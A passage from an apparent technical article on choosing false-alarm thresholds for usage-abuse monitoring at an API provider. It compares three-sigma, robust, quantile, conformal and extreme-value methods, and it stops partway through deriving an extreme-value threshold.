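Several outliers hide one another even better, an effect known as masking. Iglewicz and Hoaglin give the example of ten numbers, eight between 2.1 and 2.6 and the others 8.2 and 8.3. Anyone can see the two outliers, but their z-scores are only 1.87 and 1.91. Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, worked out the limit for m equal outliers among n values:

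√[(n − 1)(n − m) / (n × m)]

The problem came up in a search for failing disks in backup systems. The data covered 600,000 disks in groups of 14, and each disk's z-score measured how busy it was compared with the rest of its group. The scores stopped abruptly at 3.474. That is the highest score possible in a group of 14 (13 divided by the square root of 14), though the team that supplied the data had suspected a physical limit. If two disks in a group were equally overworked, neither could score above 2.36, and a three-sigma rule would miss both.

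The statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, describes Grubbs' test, which uses a lower cut-off for smaller samples. For ten values and a 5% chance of any false alarm in the whole sample, the cut-off is about 2.29, which an outlier can reach. The test still assumes that the ordinary values are normally distributed, and it looks for only one outlier at a time.

Leaving the tested value out of the baseline removes the limit. llmtrace does this by checking each value before adding it to the window, and AWS's formula does it by using an hour of data that ended a minute ago. Masking can still affect later values in llmtrace, because it adds every value to the window after checking it, even one it has just flagged. Suppose a tenant's last 100 requests cost about 5 cents each and it then sends a series of $50 requests. With the test settings, the first four require an alert. These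 inflate the standard deviation so much that the fifth has a z-score of only 4.9. llmtrace only logs a finding for that request, and by the twelfth it no longer logs one.

### Taking logarithms first

Iglewicz and Hoaglin warn that rules designed for normal data can falsely flag extreme values in skewed data, and suggest transforming the data first. The logarithm is the natural choice for usage counts. The provider takes the logarithm of every count, calculates the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms, adds three standard deviations to the mean, and converts the result back into requests to get the threshold.

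If usage is lognormal, this repair is exact, because the logarithms are normally distributed. For the lognormal from the previous section, which matched the test population's 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 levels, the ordinary three-sigma rule would flag 1.6% of accounts and the logarithmic version would flag 0.135%.

The repair makes matters worse on the test population itself. The logarithmic threshold is 495 requests, down from 614, and flags 1.8% of accounts. The logarithm of a Pareto-distributed value follows an exponential distribution, which still has a longer tail than the bell curve. Its mean lies 1/alpha above its minimum, and its standard deviation is also 1/alpha, so the three-sigma threshold is always 4/alpha above the minimum. A share of e^(−4), or 1.8%, of accounts exceeds that threshold, whatever alpha is.

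The logarithms of usage have a finite variance even when usage itself doesn't, so their estimated standard deviation converges as data accumulate. A provider that knew its accounts' usage followed a Pareto distribution from the minimum upwards could set k to 8.2 on the logarithmic scale and get a false-alarm rate of 0.01%.

Real services also have many accounts that are barely active, and taking logarithms gives those accounts a large influence on the threshold. Suppose the test population gains an equal number of accounts that each make one request a day. One request is far from 100 on the logarithmic scale, so the standard deviation increases more than sixfold and the threshold rises from 495 requests to about 23,000. The ordinary rule's threshold would only fall from 614 to 486. Accounts with no requests have no logarithm, so the provider must either leave them out or add a constant to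 every count, and either choice affects the threshold.

Iglewicz and Hoaglin also caution that someone could choose a transformation that makes real outliers look ordinary. They prefer one that makes sense for the subject. Logarithms make sense here because a doubling of usage means much the same for a small customer as for a large one. But the logarithms of usage may not be normally distributed, so the provider still has to check the tail.

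### Where the rule is adequate

The three-sigma rule works well for a single account with steady automated traffic. If many requests arrive independently at a constant average rate, the daily count is approximately normally distributed and its standard deviation is the square root of its mean. An account that averages 10,000 requests a day would have a standard deviation of 100 and a threshold of 10,300. The provider needs a few weeks of history to check that the account is that steady, and should calculate the baseline without the day it is testing.

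The rule can also work for totals over many similar accounts. If the accounts act independently and their usage has a finite variance, the total approaches a normal distribution as the number of accounts grows. A million accounts from the test population make about 167 million requests a day, with a standard deviation of 149,000, so the three-sigma threshold is only 0.27% above the mean. A weekend or a new model would move the total by far more than that because it affects many accounts at once. The provider should therefore calculate the standard deviation from past daily totals rather than from the differences between accounts.

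The number of accounts needed depends on the tail. With 1,000 accounts from the test population, a single account that makes about 14,300 requests can push an otherwise average total over the threshold. This happens on about one day in 245, while a normal distribution would produce false alarms of any kind on only one day in 740. With a million accounts, it takes an account that makes about 447,000 requests, which happens on about one day in 1,300. If alpha is below 2, no number of accounts is enough, because the largest account's usage grows as fast as the ordinary variation in the total.

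## Thresholds from medians and other robust estimators

One huge account can inflate the mean and the standard deviation. Robust estimators limit this effect by relying mainly on the order of the values. The median is the middle value of a sorted list, so it stays the same even if the busiest account's usage grows a thousandfold.

The usual robust substitute for the standard deviation is the median absolute deviation, or MAD, which is the median of the values' distances from their median. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives the example of five measurements of one length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. If someone records the fourth as 63.1, the mean rises from 6.29 to 17.65 and the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41, while the median stays at 6.28 and the MAD at 0.03. The wrong value has a z-score of only 1.79, the highest possible among five values,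 but its distance from the median is almost 1,900 times the MAD.

### Two rules and their constants

Putting the median and the MAD into the three-sigma rule gives the Hampel rule, named after the statistician Frank Hampel:

threshold = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

SAS's *The Hampel identifier* (2021) describes a version for time series that recalculates the median and the MAD over a moving window. A usage monitor could do the same with an account's recent days.

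The factor 1.4826 comes from the normal distribution, where half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre. The MAD is therefore 0.6745 standard deviations, and multiplying it by 1/0.6745, or 1.4826, gives the standard deviation. The factor is different for any other distribution. *An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025), which tests detectors on battery data, reports more false positives with 1.4826 than with a factor calculated from a 75th percentile. In the test population, the factor that converts the MAD to the standard deviation is about 6.2. Using it would give a threshold of 579 requests, the same as AWS's formula, which adds three ordinary standard deviations to the median.

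The other common rule is Tukey's fence, which John Tukey introduced in 1977 as part of the boxplot. It uses the quartiles, the values below which 25% and 75% of the data lie:

upper fence = Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)

The upper fence is Q3 + 1.5 × IQR, where IQR is the interquartile range, Q3 − Q1. The multiplier 1.5 is a convention without a rigorous derivation, but statisticians usually justify it by how few values it flags in normally distributed data. In a normal distribution, the upper fence is 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and 0.35% of values exceed it. Lin, Zhang and Tong (2025), in *When Tukey meets Chauvenet*, note that a multiplier of 1.72 would match the three-sigma rule.

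### How much contamination each rule can take

Contamination is misuse, or other traffic that doesn't belong, inside the data used to compute the baseline. An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of contamination that can push the estimate arbitrarily far. A single value can do this to the mean or the standard deviation, so their breakdown point is effectively 0 in a large sample. Tukey's fence has a breakdown point of 25%, because contamination that fills the top quarter of the data determines the upper quartile. The median and the MAD have a breakdown point of 50%, which is the highest possible because the clean data must be the majority.

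The table shows the effect of replacing some of the test population with abusive accounts that each make 5,000 requests a day.

| Share of accounts replaced | Mean + 3 standard deviations | Tukey's fence | Hampel rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 614 | 267 | 239 |
| 5% | 3,598 | 297 | 255 |
| 10% | 5,021 | 341 | 273 |
| 26% | 7,795 | 12,323 | 378 |

With 5% contamination, the three-sigma threshold rises to about 3,600 requests, while the median moves only from 132 to 135. With 10%, the threshold exceeds 5,000 and misses every abusive account. Tukey's fence works until contamination reaches the upper quartile, then fails worse than the three-sigma rule.

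It is unlikely that 5% of a provider's accounts are abusive. In the earlier example, the share was 1 in 10,000. At that share, abusive accounts making 5,000 requests each would raise the three-sigma threshold only from 614 to 637. If they made a million requests each, the threshold would rise to about 30,300. The Hampel threshold would stay at 239 in both cases.

High contamination is more likely in a single account's history, because a thief who uses a stolen key for three days contaminates 10% of a 30-day baseline. Robust rules also help with the masking seen in llmtrace, where a series of $50 requests stopped looking unusual by the twelfth. Over the same window of 100 requests, the Hampel rule would flag the first fifty, after which expensive requests would make up half the window. An attacker who raises usage slowly enough can still shift a median, as a later section explains.

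The MAD can also fail in the opposite direction, by falling to zero. If just over half of a service's accounts make exactly one request a day, the median is 1 and the MAD is 0, so the Hampel rule flags every account that makes two. Similarly, if an account's scheduled job sends exactly 1,440 requests on most days, the MAD of its daily counts is 0 and the rule flags a day with 1,441. *Robust PCA for skewed data and its outlier map* (Hubert, Rousseeuw and Verdonck, 2009) uses weekly price changes for 125 companies and leaves out the weeks in which more than half the prices did not move. A provider could similarly leave out inactive accounts, or set a minimum value for the MAD.

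### Why robust rules flag so many legitimate accounts

On the clean test population, the Hampel threshold is 239 requests and flags 11.3% of legitimate accounts. Tukey's fence is 267 requests and flags 8.6%. In a population of a million accounts, the Hampel rule would send about 113,000 false alerts a day to a team that can review 200. The three-sigma rule flags only 1.07% of legitimate accounts.

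The robust rules do worse here because they resist large values. The heavy tail increases the standard deviation to 149 requests, which raises the three-sigma threshold closer to where it should be. The MAD is 24.1, or 35.8 after scaling, because it measures only how closely the ordinary accounts cluster around the median. The Hampel rule does not distinguish legitimate accounts in the tail from contamination.

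Other skewed distributions cause the same problem. In *Outlier detection and a tail-adjusted boxplot based on extreme value theory*, Bhattacharya and Beirlant (2019) calculated that about 5% of exponentially distributed values lie above Tukey's upper fence, and 7.3% of values from a Pareto distribution with an alpha of 4. Tukey also used an outer fence, with a multiplier of 3, to mark values as "far out". In *Measuring heavy-tailedness of distributions*, Jordanova and Petkova (2017) reported that only about one in a million normally distributed values lies above this outer fence. In the test population, 4.1% of accounts lie above it.

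Adjusting the multiplier for sample size doesn't solve this. Tong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ChauBoxplot and AdaptiveBoxplot*, warn that a fixed fence flags more and more ordinary points as the data set grows. They describe a multiplier that increases with the number of values, so that the boxplot wrongly flags half a value on average regardless of sample size. For a million accounts, the multiplier is about 3.2. If usage were normal, the upper fence would wrongly flag a quarter of an account on average, but in the test population it flags about 37,000. Tong and colleagues caution that these methods assume normal data and can mislead when the data are skewed or heavy-tailed.

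### Correcting for skew

The MAD treats distances above and below the median alike, although usage spreads much further above it. One fix is to calculate a separate MAD for each side. The upper MAD is the median distance from the median among values above it, which equals the upper quartile minus the median. Verardi and Vermandele (2016), in *Outlier identification for skewed and/or heavy-tailed unimodal multivariate distributions*, base their measure of how unusual a value is on these separate spreads. In the test population, the upper MAD is 42.2. Using it in the Hampel rule raises the threshold to 319 and roughly halves the false alarm rate, to 5.5%.

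Hubert and Vandervieren (2008), in *An adjusted boxplot for skewed distributions*, instead stretch Tukey's fence according to a robust measure of skewness, the medcouple. To calculate it, pair every value above the median with every value below it. For each pair, take the upper value's distance from the median minus the lower value's distance, and divide by the sum of the two distances. The medcouple, MC, is the median of the results. It is 0 for a symmetric distribution and approaches 1 when the upper side is much more spread out. If it is positive, the upper fence is

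Q3 + 1.5 × e^(3 × MC) × (Q3 − Q1)

The test population has a medcouple of about 0.44, which puts the fence almost four times as far above the upper quartile. The threshold rises to 524, and 1.6% of accounts exceed it.

This correction can greatly reduce the number of flags on real data. Hubert and colleagues used it in a method that examines several variables at once, which they applied to the spending of 869 American households. The version that ignored skewness flagged 198 households, and the corrected version flagged 24. The researchers considered 24 more realistic, though the data didn't show which households were true outliers.

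Verardi and Vermandele describe the limits of the adjusted fence. Hubert and Vandervieren chose its constants by simulating many skewed distributions, aiming for about 0.7% of clean values to fall outside the fence. A provider that wanted a different rate would have to repeat the simulations. The simulated distributions all had medcouples below 0.6, so the rate may be quite different for more skewed data. The fence also adjusts only for skewness, not for how heavy the tails are, and even a symmetric distribution, with a medcouple of 0, can have very heavy tails.

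Even at the intended rate of 0.7%, a million accounts would produce 7,000 false alarms a day. In simulations by Cavus (2025, *ggskewboxplots*), several skew-adjusted boxplots clearly outperformed Tukey's. But the samples had at most 100 values and the charts showed error rates from 0% to 10%, so the simulations can't show whether a rule achieves a rate of 0.01%.

### More precise measures of spread

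Another drawback of the MAD is that it makes inefficient use of the data. According to NIST's *sn scale*, its efficiency on normal data is 37%, which means it needs about 2.7 times as many values as the standard deviation to be equally precise. The statisticians Peter Rousseeuw and Christophe Croux proposed two alternatives that also have a breakdown point of 50% and don't measure distances from a centre:

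- Sn takes each value's median distance to the other values, and then the median of those medians. Its efficiency on normal data is about 58%.
- Qn takes the distances between all pairs of values and finds the level below which a quarter of them lie. Its efficiency is about 82%.

Qn's extra precision helps most when an account has a short history. With 30 days of roughly normally distributed usage, the standard error is about 21% of the estimate for the scaled MAD, 14% for Qn, and 13% for the standard deviation.

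But Sn and Qn also need constants (1.1926 and 2.2219) to match the standard deviation of normal data, and they too describe the middle of the distribution. On the test population they do slightly worse than the MAD. The table compares them with the other rules, including the Hampel rule applied to the logarithms of usage.

| Rule | Threshold (requests per day) | Legitimate accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
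| Median + 3 Qn | 230 | 12.5% |
| Median + 3 Sn | 236 | 11.7% |
| Hampel rule | 239 | 11.3% |
| Tukey's fence | 267 | 8.6% |
| Hampel rule on logarithms | 311 | 5.9% |
| Hampel rule with upper MAD | 319 | 5.5% |
| Fence adjusted by the medcouple | 524 | 1.6% |
| Mean + 3 standard deviations | 614 | 1.07% |
| Correct threshold for the target rate | 3,981 | 0.01% |

### Why not simply raise the multiplier?

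Robust rules don't have to use a multiplier of 3. The Hampel rule gives the correct threshold for the test population with a multiplier of about 108, and Tukey's fence does so with about 61.5. The threshold would still be nearly immune to contamination.

The difficulty is in finding those numbers. Lin and colleagues give a general formula for the fence's multiplier, which for a false-alarm rate f becomes

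k = (Q(1 − f) − Q3) / (Q3 − Q1)

where Q(1 − f) is the level that a share f of legitimate accounts exceeds. That level is the threshold the provider is looking for. When the provider puts this k into the fence, the quartiles cancel out and only Q(1 − f) is left. Lin and colleagues tested their version on 50,000 values from a skewed distribution whose type they knew, and it flagged only two. They acknowledge that assuming a known distribution may not be realistic.

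A provider can't work out k from the robust estimates either. Two services could both match the test population up to 631 requests, the level that 1 account in 100 exceeds, and follow power laws above it with an alpha of 1.5 at the first service and 4 at the second. Both would have the same median, MAD, quartiles and medcouple, so the Hampel rule and both fences would give them identical thresholds. But the level that 1 account in 10,000 exceeds would be about 13,600 requests at the first service and 2,000 at the second. To set its threshold at that level, the Hampel rule would need a multiplier of about 376 at the first and 52 at the second. With the test population's multiplier of 108, it would flag about 630 accounts per million at the first and 6 at the second, instead of the intended 100.

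A better measure of the middle wouldn't solve this problem, because you can't learn how large the top 1% of accounts are from an estimate that ignores their size. *The identification of multiple outliers* (Davies and Gather, 1993) defines an outlier by its position relative to a model of the good observations. For a usage threshold, that model has to include the tail.

### Robust scores with a threshold from the tail

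A provider can still use the median and the MAD to put accounts on a common scale, then set the threshold from the tail of the resulting scores. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) describes a similar detector for data with many measurements. It subtracts the median, divides by the MAD, and calibrates its cutoff on an empirical null, the observed distribution of scores for ordinary data.

If all accounts share one median and one MAD, scores computed from them rank accounts in the same order as the request counts do. Flagging the top 0.01% of scores therefore flags the same accounts as flagging the top 0.01% of counts.

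The method becomes useful when each account has its own median and MAD. Suppose one account has a median of 100 requests a day and a scaled MAD of 10, and another has a median of 10,000 and a scaled MAD of 1,000. A day with 160 requests on the first account and one with 16,000 on the second both score 6. The provider can pool the scores, so 1,000 accounts with 30 days of history supply 30,000 scores for estimating the tail, while a single account would supply far too few. Pooling assumes that the scores have similar tails across accounts, which may not hold for a nightly job and a developer who occasionally starts twenty agents. The provider could pool scores only among similar accounts, but each group would then have fewer scores.

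Calibrating on the tail also loses most of the protection against contamination. The level that 1 account in 10,000 exceeds has a breakdown point of 0.01%, which is exactly the share of accounts that were abusive in the earlier example. *Data-adaptive trimming of the Hill estimator and detection of outliers* (2018) offers a partial remedy for power-law tails, a version of the Hill estimator that leaves out some of the largest values, with the number chosen by a statistical test. The method assumes that the contamination is at the very top of the data. In a test population of a million, about 57 legitimate accounts make more than 5,000 requests, so abusive accounts at 5,000 would be below them and could remain in the estimate.

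## Thresholds from observed quantiles

The most direct method is to set the threshold at an empirical quantile of past usage. The provider sorts usage counts from yesterday or last month and finds the level that the desired share of accounts exceeded. With a million accounts and a target false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the threshold is the 100th-largest count.

Setting a threshold from observed quantiles requires no assumption about the shape of the tail. Sorting the counts and reading off the quantile would give roughly the right threshold at both services in the previous section, which robust estimates did not distinguish. The method also works when alpha is below 2 and the sample standard deviation does not converge.

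Cloudflare's *Volumetric Abuse Detection* sets limits this way for individual operations on a website, such as logging in. It counts each session's requests in ten-minute periods over the past seven days, shows the 50%, 90% and 99% quantiles, and recommends one limit. Cloudflare warns customers that relying on a single quantile may cause false positives when there are many outliers. A 99% quantile would be too low for the usage monitor in this example, because 10,000 of every million accounts would exceed it.

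A cap on usage can make an empirical quantile useless. If the provider of the test population capped every account at 3,000 requests a day, about 200 accounts per million would hit the cap. The 100th-largest count would be 3,000, and no account could exceed it. The provider would have to count attempted requests instead.

### How much data a quantile needs

Only the accounts near the threshold determine where it falls, so the precision of the estimate depends on how many accounts lie above it. With n accounts and a false-alarm rate of f, that number averages n × f and varies by about its square root. For a million accounts and a rate of 0.01%, it is 100 give or take 10, an error of 10%. In a power law, a 10% error in the share of accounts moves the level by only 10% divided by alpha. The relative standard error of the threshold is therefore about

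1 / (alpha × √(n × f))

For the test population this is 4%, or 160 requests on a threshold of 3,981.

The table shows results for smaller baselines. Each range covers the middle 90% of the results from baselines drawn at random from the test population.

| Accounts in the baseline | Expected number above the correct level | Threshold (requests per day) | Legitimate accounts flagged per million |
|---|---|---|---|
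| 1,000,000 | 100 | 3,740 to 4,270 | 84 to 117 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 3,320 to 5,080 | 54 to 157 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2,570 to 13,060 | 5 to 300 |

With 10,000 accounts, the threshold is the largest count in the baseline, which is nearly useless as an estimate. A large provider can therefore use empirical quantiles for its whole customer base, but not for a group of a few thousand customers or for a single account. Observing a one-in-10,000 day for a single account would take more than 27 years of daily counts, and the account's usage would have changed many times by then.

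Adding more days of data helps less than proportionally. A million accounts supply 30 million daily counts in a month, but the heaviest accounts are largely the same every day, so the month's tail contains far fewer than 30 times as many independent observations than one day does. Cloudflare makes no recommendation when an operation has too little traffic. A usage monitor could accept a higher false-alarm rate for small groups, pool similar groups, or extrapolate beyond the data with an extreme-value model.

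### Conformal p-values

Conformal prediction turns the sorted list into a method with a guarantee that holds for any sample size. It replaces the question of where the threshold lies with the question of how a new account ranks among known legitimate ones. The steps are:

1. Collect n legitimate accounts for calibration and give each a score. The score can be the number of requests, or a robust score like those in the previous section. If a trained model produces the scores, it has to learn from different data.
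2. Score the new account in the same way.
3. Count the calibration scores that are at least as high as the new one, and calculate

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

4. Raise an alert if p is no larger than the target false-alarm rate.

The result is a p-value, the chance that a legitimate account would look at least this extreme. Suppose three of 999 calibration accounts made at least as many requests as the new account. The new account's p-value is then 4/1,000, or 0.4%.

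Suppose the new account is legitimate and nothing distinguishes it from the calibration accounts except the order in which they arrived. Then it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so its chance of being among the top r is r/(n + 1). Ties can only lower this chance. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) develops much of the theory for using these ranks to detect outliers.

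With n calibration accounts, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which an account receives when it exceeds all of them. An alert threshold of p ≤ 1 in 10,000 therefore requires at least 9,999 calibration accounts. With 5,000, the monitor would never raise an alert, no matter how many requests an account made.

The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration accounts and the new account is equally likely. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) points out that data collected over time often violate this assumption because their order carries information. Usage data violate it, and if everyone's usage doubles after calibration, the false-alarm rate in the test population rises from 0.01% to 0.057%. Conformal methods that adapt as usage changes belong with the other ways of updating a baseline.

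If only the mix of customers has changed, the provider can correct the threshold by reweighting the calibration set. For example, if business customers go from 5% to 10% of accounts and each kind of customer behaves as before, the provider can count each business account about twice and every other account slightly less than once. Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, tested such weights on simulated particle-physics data whose scores had drifted by 25%. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the actual rate was about 10% without weights and about 4.5% with the exact weights. A provider would have to estimate the weights.

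### What the guarantee leaves out

The guaranteed rate is an average over all the calibration sets that the provider might have drawn. The provider has only one set, which may give a higher rate. Bates and colleagues show that the actual false-alarm rate follows a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1) × f rounded down. With 9,999 calibration accounts and a target of 0.01%, the average rate equals the target, but about one provider in seven would get more than twice as many false alarms as intended.

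Bates and colleagues also adjust the p-values so that they hold for a chosen share of calibration sets. If that share is 90%, the smallest possible p-value rises from about 1/n to about 4.6/n, and a 1-in-10,000 alert needs about 46,000 calibration accounts instead of 9,999. That seems reasonable for a provider with a million accounts, but a small customer group doesn't have enough accounts to meet the requirement.

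The false-alarm rate is also an average over all customers. Suppose 10,000 of a provider's million accounts belong to businesses, including the 100 heaviest. If the threshold flags those 100 each day, the overall false-alarm rate is 0.01%, as promised, but the daily rate is 1% for businesses and zero for everyone else. Araz and Spannowsky had the same problem in a simulation with six groups. Pooled p-values looked correct overall, but the average p-value, which should have been 0.5 in every group, ranged from 0.33 in one group to 0.66 in another.

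Calibrating each group separately fixes this, as long as the provider defines the groups before it looks at the results. But each threshold then has to be estimated from that group's data alone. The 10,000 businesses are barely enough for a 1-in-10,000 alert, and their threshold would be as unreliable as the one in the last row of the table above.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the monitor detects any misuse, since a monitor that never raises an alert also keeps its false-alarm rate below 0.01%. In the test population, an abusive account that makes 3,000 requests a day has a p-value of about 0.02%. That is above 0.01%, so the monitor misses the account, and more calibration data won't change that. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) compared 24 combinations of data set and detector. Detection depended mainly on how many anomalies scored higher than nearly all normal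 cases. A detector could usually rank anomalies above normal cases and still find very few of them at a strict threshold.

### Testing many accounts at once

A fixed false-alarm rate limits the number of false alerts but not their share of all alerts. A provider may prefer to limit that share, for example to 20% on average. The average share is the false-discovery rate, which equals 1 minus the average precision if days without alerts count as having no false ones.

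The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls it. The provider sorts the p-values of all m accounts from smallest to largest and compares the k-th smallest with k/m times the target share. It finds the largest k that passes and flags that account and all those ranked above it. Here are the five smallest p-values among ten accounts, with a target of 20%:

| Rank k | p-value | Limit (k/10 × 20%) | Within the limit? |
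|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 3 | 0.052 | 0.06 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.071 | 0.08 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.10 | No |

The other five p-values are larger and also fail. The largest rank that passes is 4, so the provider flags four accounts, including the second, even though it missed its own limit. If all ten accounts were legitimate, about 0.7 of them on average would have a p-value of 0.071 or less. Four accounts do, so roughly 0.7 of the four alerts, or 18%, should be false.

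P-values computed from the same calibration set are dependent. If the calibration accounts are unusually quiet, every new account looks more extreme. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still works despite this dependence, as long as the legitimate accounts being tested are independent.

The target again holds only on average. One of Araz and Spannowsky's simulations had 200 candidates, 10 real signals and a target of 10%. The procedure found all 10 signals and added two false ones, so 17% of that list was false. Over 2,000 repetitions, the average false share stayed within the target. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) develops limits on the false share in a single batch.

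On the test population, the procedure works well against very heavy misuse. Suppose 100 of a million accounts are abusive and make 10,000 requests a day each, and the provider accepts that 10% of alerts will be false. The procedure sets the threshold at about 9,600 requests and flags about 111 accounts, of which 11 are legitimate. If the abusive accounts make 5,000 requests instead, about 57 legitimate accounts make more requests than they do. No threshold can then catch the abusive accounts with only 10% false alerts, so the procedure will usually flag nobody. A fixed threshold of 3,981 requests would produce about 200 alerts, half of them real. The ten reviewers can handle exactly that many, so the fixed rate is clearly better for a team with their capacity.

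The procedure also needs more calibration data than a fixed threshold does. Because no p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1), the shortest list it can ever produce has

m / (q × (n + 1))

accounts, where q is the target share of false alerts. With a million accounts to test, 9,999 for calibration and a target of 10%, that is 1,000 accounts. A hundred abusive accounts could far exceed everyone else and the procedure would still almost always stay silent. With 999,999 calibration accounts, the minimum falls to 10.

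Another drawback is that whether an account is flagged depends on the other accounts in its batch. Hennhöfer and Preisach kept an anomaly and its p-value the same while adding normal cases to the batch. The procedure flagged the anomaly 75% of the time in a batch of 25 and 45% of the time in a batch of 250. A provider would find it hard to explain to a customer why the same usage raised an alert one day but not the next.

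### Checking a threshold afterwards

A provider can test any threshold by counting how many legitimate accounts exceed it in later data. Banks have tested their forecasts of trading losses this way since the 1990s, under rules that include the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). A bank forecasts a loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days, then counts the days on which it did.

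If the threshold is correct and accounts behave independently, the count follows a binomial distribution. A million legitimate accounts and a rate of 0.01% give an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. But an empirical threshold has an error of its own, which makes the count vary more. Araz and Spannowsky give the factor by which the variance grows as approximately

1 + (number of accounts tested / number of calibration accounts)

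With a million of each, the variance doubles and the standard deviation rises from 10 to 14. A count of 125 would look suspicious under the simple binomial calculation, but a properly calibrated threshold can easily produce it.

Small exceedance counts leave more doubt about a model's accuracy. The current version of the bank rules, the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, uses 250 days, over which an accurate model should average 2.5 exceedances. An accurate model has a 10.8% chance of producing five or more. If losses exceed a model's forecast twice as often as they should, there is still a 43.9% chance of four or fewer exceedances. No single cut-off avoids both errors, so the committee uses a green zone for up to four exceedances, an amber zone for five to nine, and a red zone for ten or more. In the amber zone, the supervisor should encourage the bank to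 supply more information before the supervisor takes action. A provider could treat a small customer group the same way.

The provider can detect drift sooner by also counting accounts above a lower threshold. If everyone's usage in the test population grows by 5%, the number above the 1-in-10,000 threshold rises from 100 to about 113, an increase of less than one standard deviation. The number above the 1-in-100 threshold rises from 10,000 to about 11,300, an increase of more than nine standard deviations. Different parts of the distribution can change separately, so this early warning doesn't replace the count in the tail.

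A threshold can produce the expected total number of false alarms even if it is too low on some days and too high on others. One that averages 100 false alarms a day, for example, may produce 140 on every weekday and none at weekends. *GARCH-UGH* (2021), which tests forecasts of financial losses, treats clusters of exceedances as a sign that the model has missed a change in volatility. The standard test for clustering, introduced by the economist Peter Christoffersen, checks whether an exceedance on one day makes another more likely the next day. As *Real-time VaR Calculations for Crypto Derivatives in kdb+/q* (2023) notes, this test compares only consecutive days, so it can miss other patterns, such as a weekly one.

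False alarms also tend to cluster, because a legitimate account that exceeds the threshold today will probably exceed it again tomorrow. It makes more sense to compare false alarms across days and customer groups. If a group with 1% of the accounts produces 60 of the day's 100 false alarms, it needs its own threshold.

All these checks require the provider to know which exceedances were legitimate, which reviewers can determine by examining every alert or a random sample. The checks also require data that were not used to set the threshold. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), which looks for distillation in batches of queries, keeps a pool of harmless queries solely for measuring its false-positive rate.

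### Misuse in the calibration data

Calibration accounts should be legitimate, but a provider that uses last month's traffic will include some misuse it didn't notice. Heavy abusive accounts rank near the top and raise the threshold. If 50 of the top 100 accounts in the test population are abusive, the threshold becomes the 50th-largest legitimate count, about 5,250 requests. The false-alarm rate falls to half its target, and abusive accounts between 3,981 and 5,250 requests go unnoticed.

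Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured this effect on six image datasets. With 5% contamination and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the actual rate was 0.4%, and the detector would have found almost twice as many outliers if it had been calibrated on clean data. False alarms rise instead if the contaminating accounts have unusually low scores, which an attacker might arrange.

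Deleting the highest scores without checking them is a poor remedy because it also removes legitimate heavy users. When Bashari and colleagues tried it, the false-alarm rate rose to 3.6%. Checking 50 randomly chosen cases and calibrating only on the clean ones was no better, since 50 cases can't produce a p-value as small as 1%. The team recovered most of the lost detection and kept the false-alarm rate at 0.8% by having people label the 50 highest scores and removing only the confirmed outliers.

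The number of accounts to check depends on how high the abusive accounts rank by request volume. Suppose the calibration data contain 100 abusive accounts that each send 5,000 requests a day, and about 57 legitimate accounts send more. The threshold is then 5,000, so none of the abusive accounts exceeds it. Checking the top 100 accounts finds only about 43 of the abusive ones and leaves the threshold at 5,000. Checking the top 157 finds all 100 and takes the ten reviewers less than a day.

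## Thresholds from extreme-value models

Sorting the counts gives a poor threshold when a provider has only 10,000 accounts and wants 1 false alarm per 10,000, because the threshold is then just the largest count. With an extreme-value model, the provider instead fits a curve to the few hundred largest counts and reads the threshold off that curve, even if the threshold is higher than any count so far.

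Dutch engineers needed this kind of extrapolation after a North Sea storm killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953. They had to find a dike height that the sea would almost never exceed, but the records contained few or no floods that high. *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) applied the same theory to streams of monitoring data, and most later work on anomaly thresholds builds on it.

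### The Pickands-Balkema-de Haan theorem

The central limit theorem explains why averages from very different populations follow the same bell curve. The Pickands-Balkema-de Haan theorem does something similar for tails. Choose a high level u and look only at the accounts above it. Each account's excess is the amount by which its usage exceeds u. For nearly every continuous distribution in a textbook, the excesses approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, and the approximation improves as u rises:

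P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + xi × y / sigma)^(−1/xi)

The left side is the chance that an account already above u exceeds it by more than y. The scale parameter, sigma, sets the typical size of the excesses and depends on u. The shape parameter, xi, sets how heavy the tail is, and its sign separates three types:

- If xi is positive, the tail is a power law and xi equals 1/alpha.
- If xi is 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/sigma), an exponential decline. The normal distribution belongs here, and so does the lognormal, despite its heavy tail, because it eventually thins out faster than any power law.
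- If xi is negative, the tail stops at a maximum value, u − sigma/xi.

In the test population, the generalized Pareto formula is exact at every level u. An account above u exceeds u + y with probability (1 + y/u)^(−2.5), which is the formula with xi = 0.4 and sigma = 0.4u.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose the baseline has n accounts, N_u of them exceed u, and the provider wants a false-alarm rate of q. The share of accounts above some higher level z is the share above u multiplied by the chance that an excess is larger than z − u:

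P(X > z) = (N_u / n) × (1 + xi × (z − u) / sigma)^(−1/xi)

Setting this equal to q and solving for z gives the threshold:

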